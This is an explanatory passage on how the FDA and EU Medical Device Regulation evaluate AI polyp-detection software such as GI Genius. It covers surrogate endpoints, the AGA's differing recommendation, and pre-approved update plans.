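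The FDA can authorise a new kind of device based on a surrogate endpoint, even if no equivalent device exists. In 2021 it authorised GI Genius, the first AI system for finding polyps. The main evidence was a trial in which doctors found adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of patients with the software and 42.0% without it. The AGA later judged that this type of evidence was not enough to recommend using such software. The two decisions are compatible because the FDA was deciding whether to allow the device, while the AGA was deciding whether to advise doctors to use this kind of software.

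To deal with changing versions, the FDA also lets a company submit a plan describing the updates it intends to make and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the company can release those updates without applying again. This lets improvements reach patients faster, but a hospital may be using a version that passed the agreed accuracy tests and was never tested in a trial.

Although European law sounds stricter, it can count an accurate diagnosis as the clinical benefit of diagnostic software. The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and defines clinical benefit as a meaningful, measurable effect that is relevant to patients, but the definition expressly includes outcomes "related to diagnosis". Manufacturers must also keep collecting clinical data after the product goes on sale. A company that claims only that its software finds more polyps could presumably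 meet that requirement with data on polyp detection alone.
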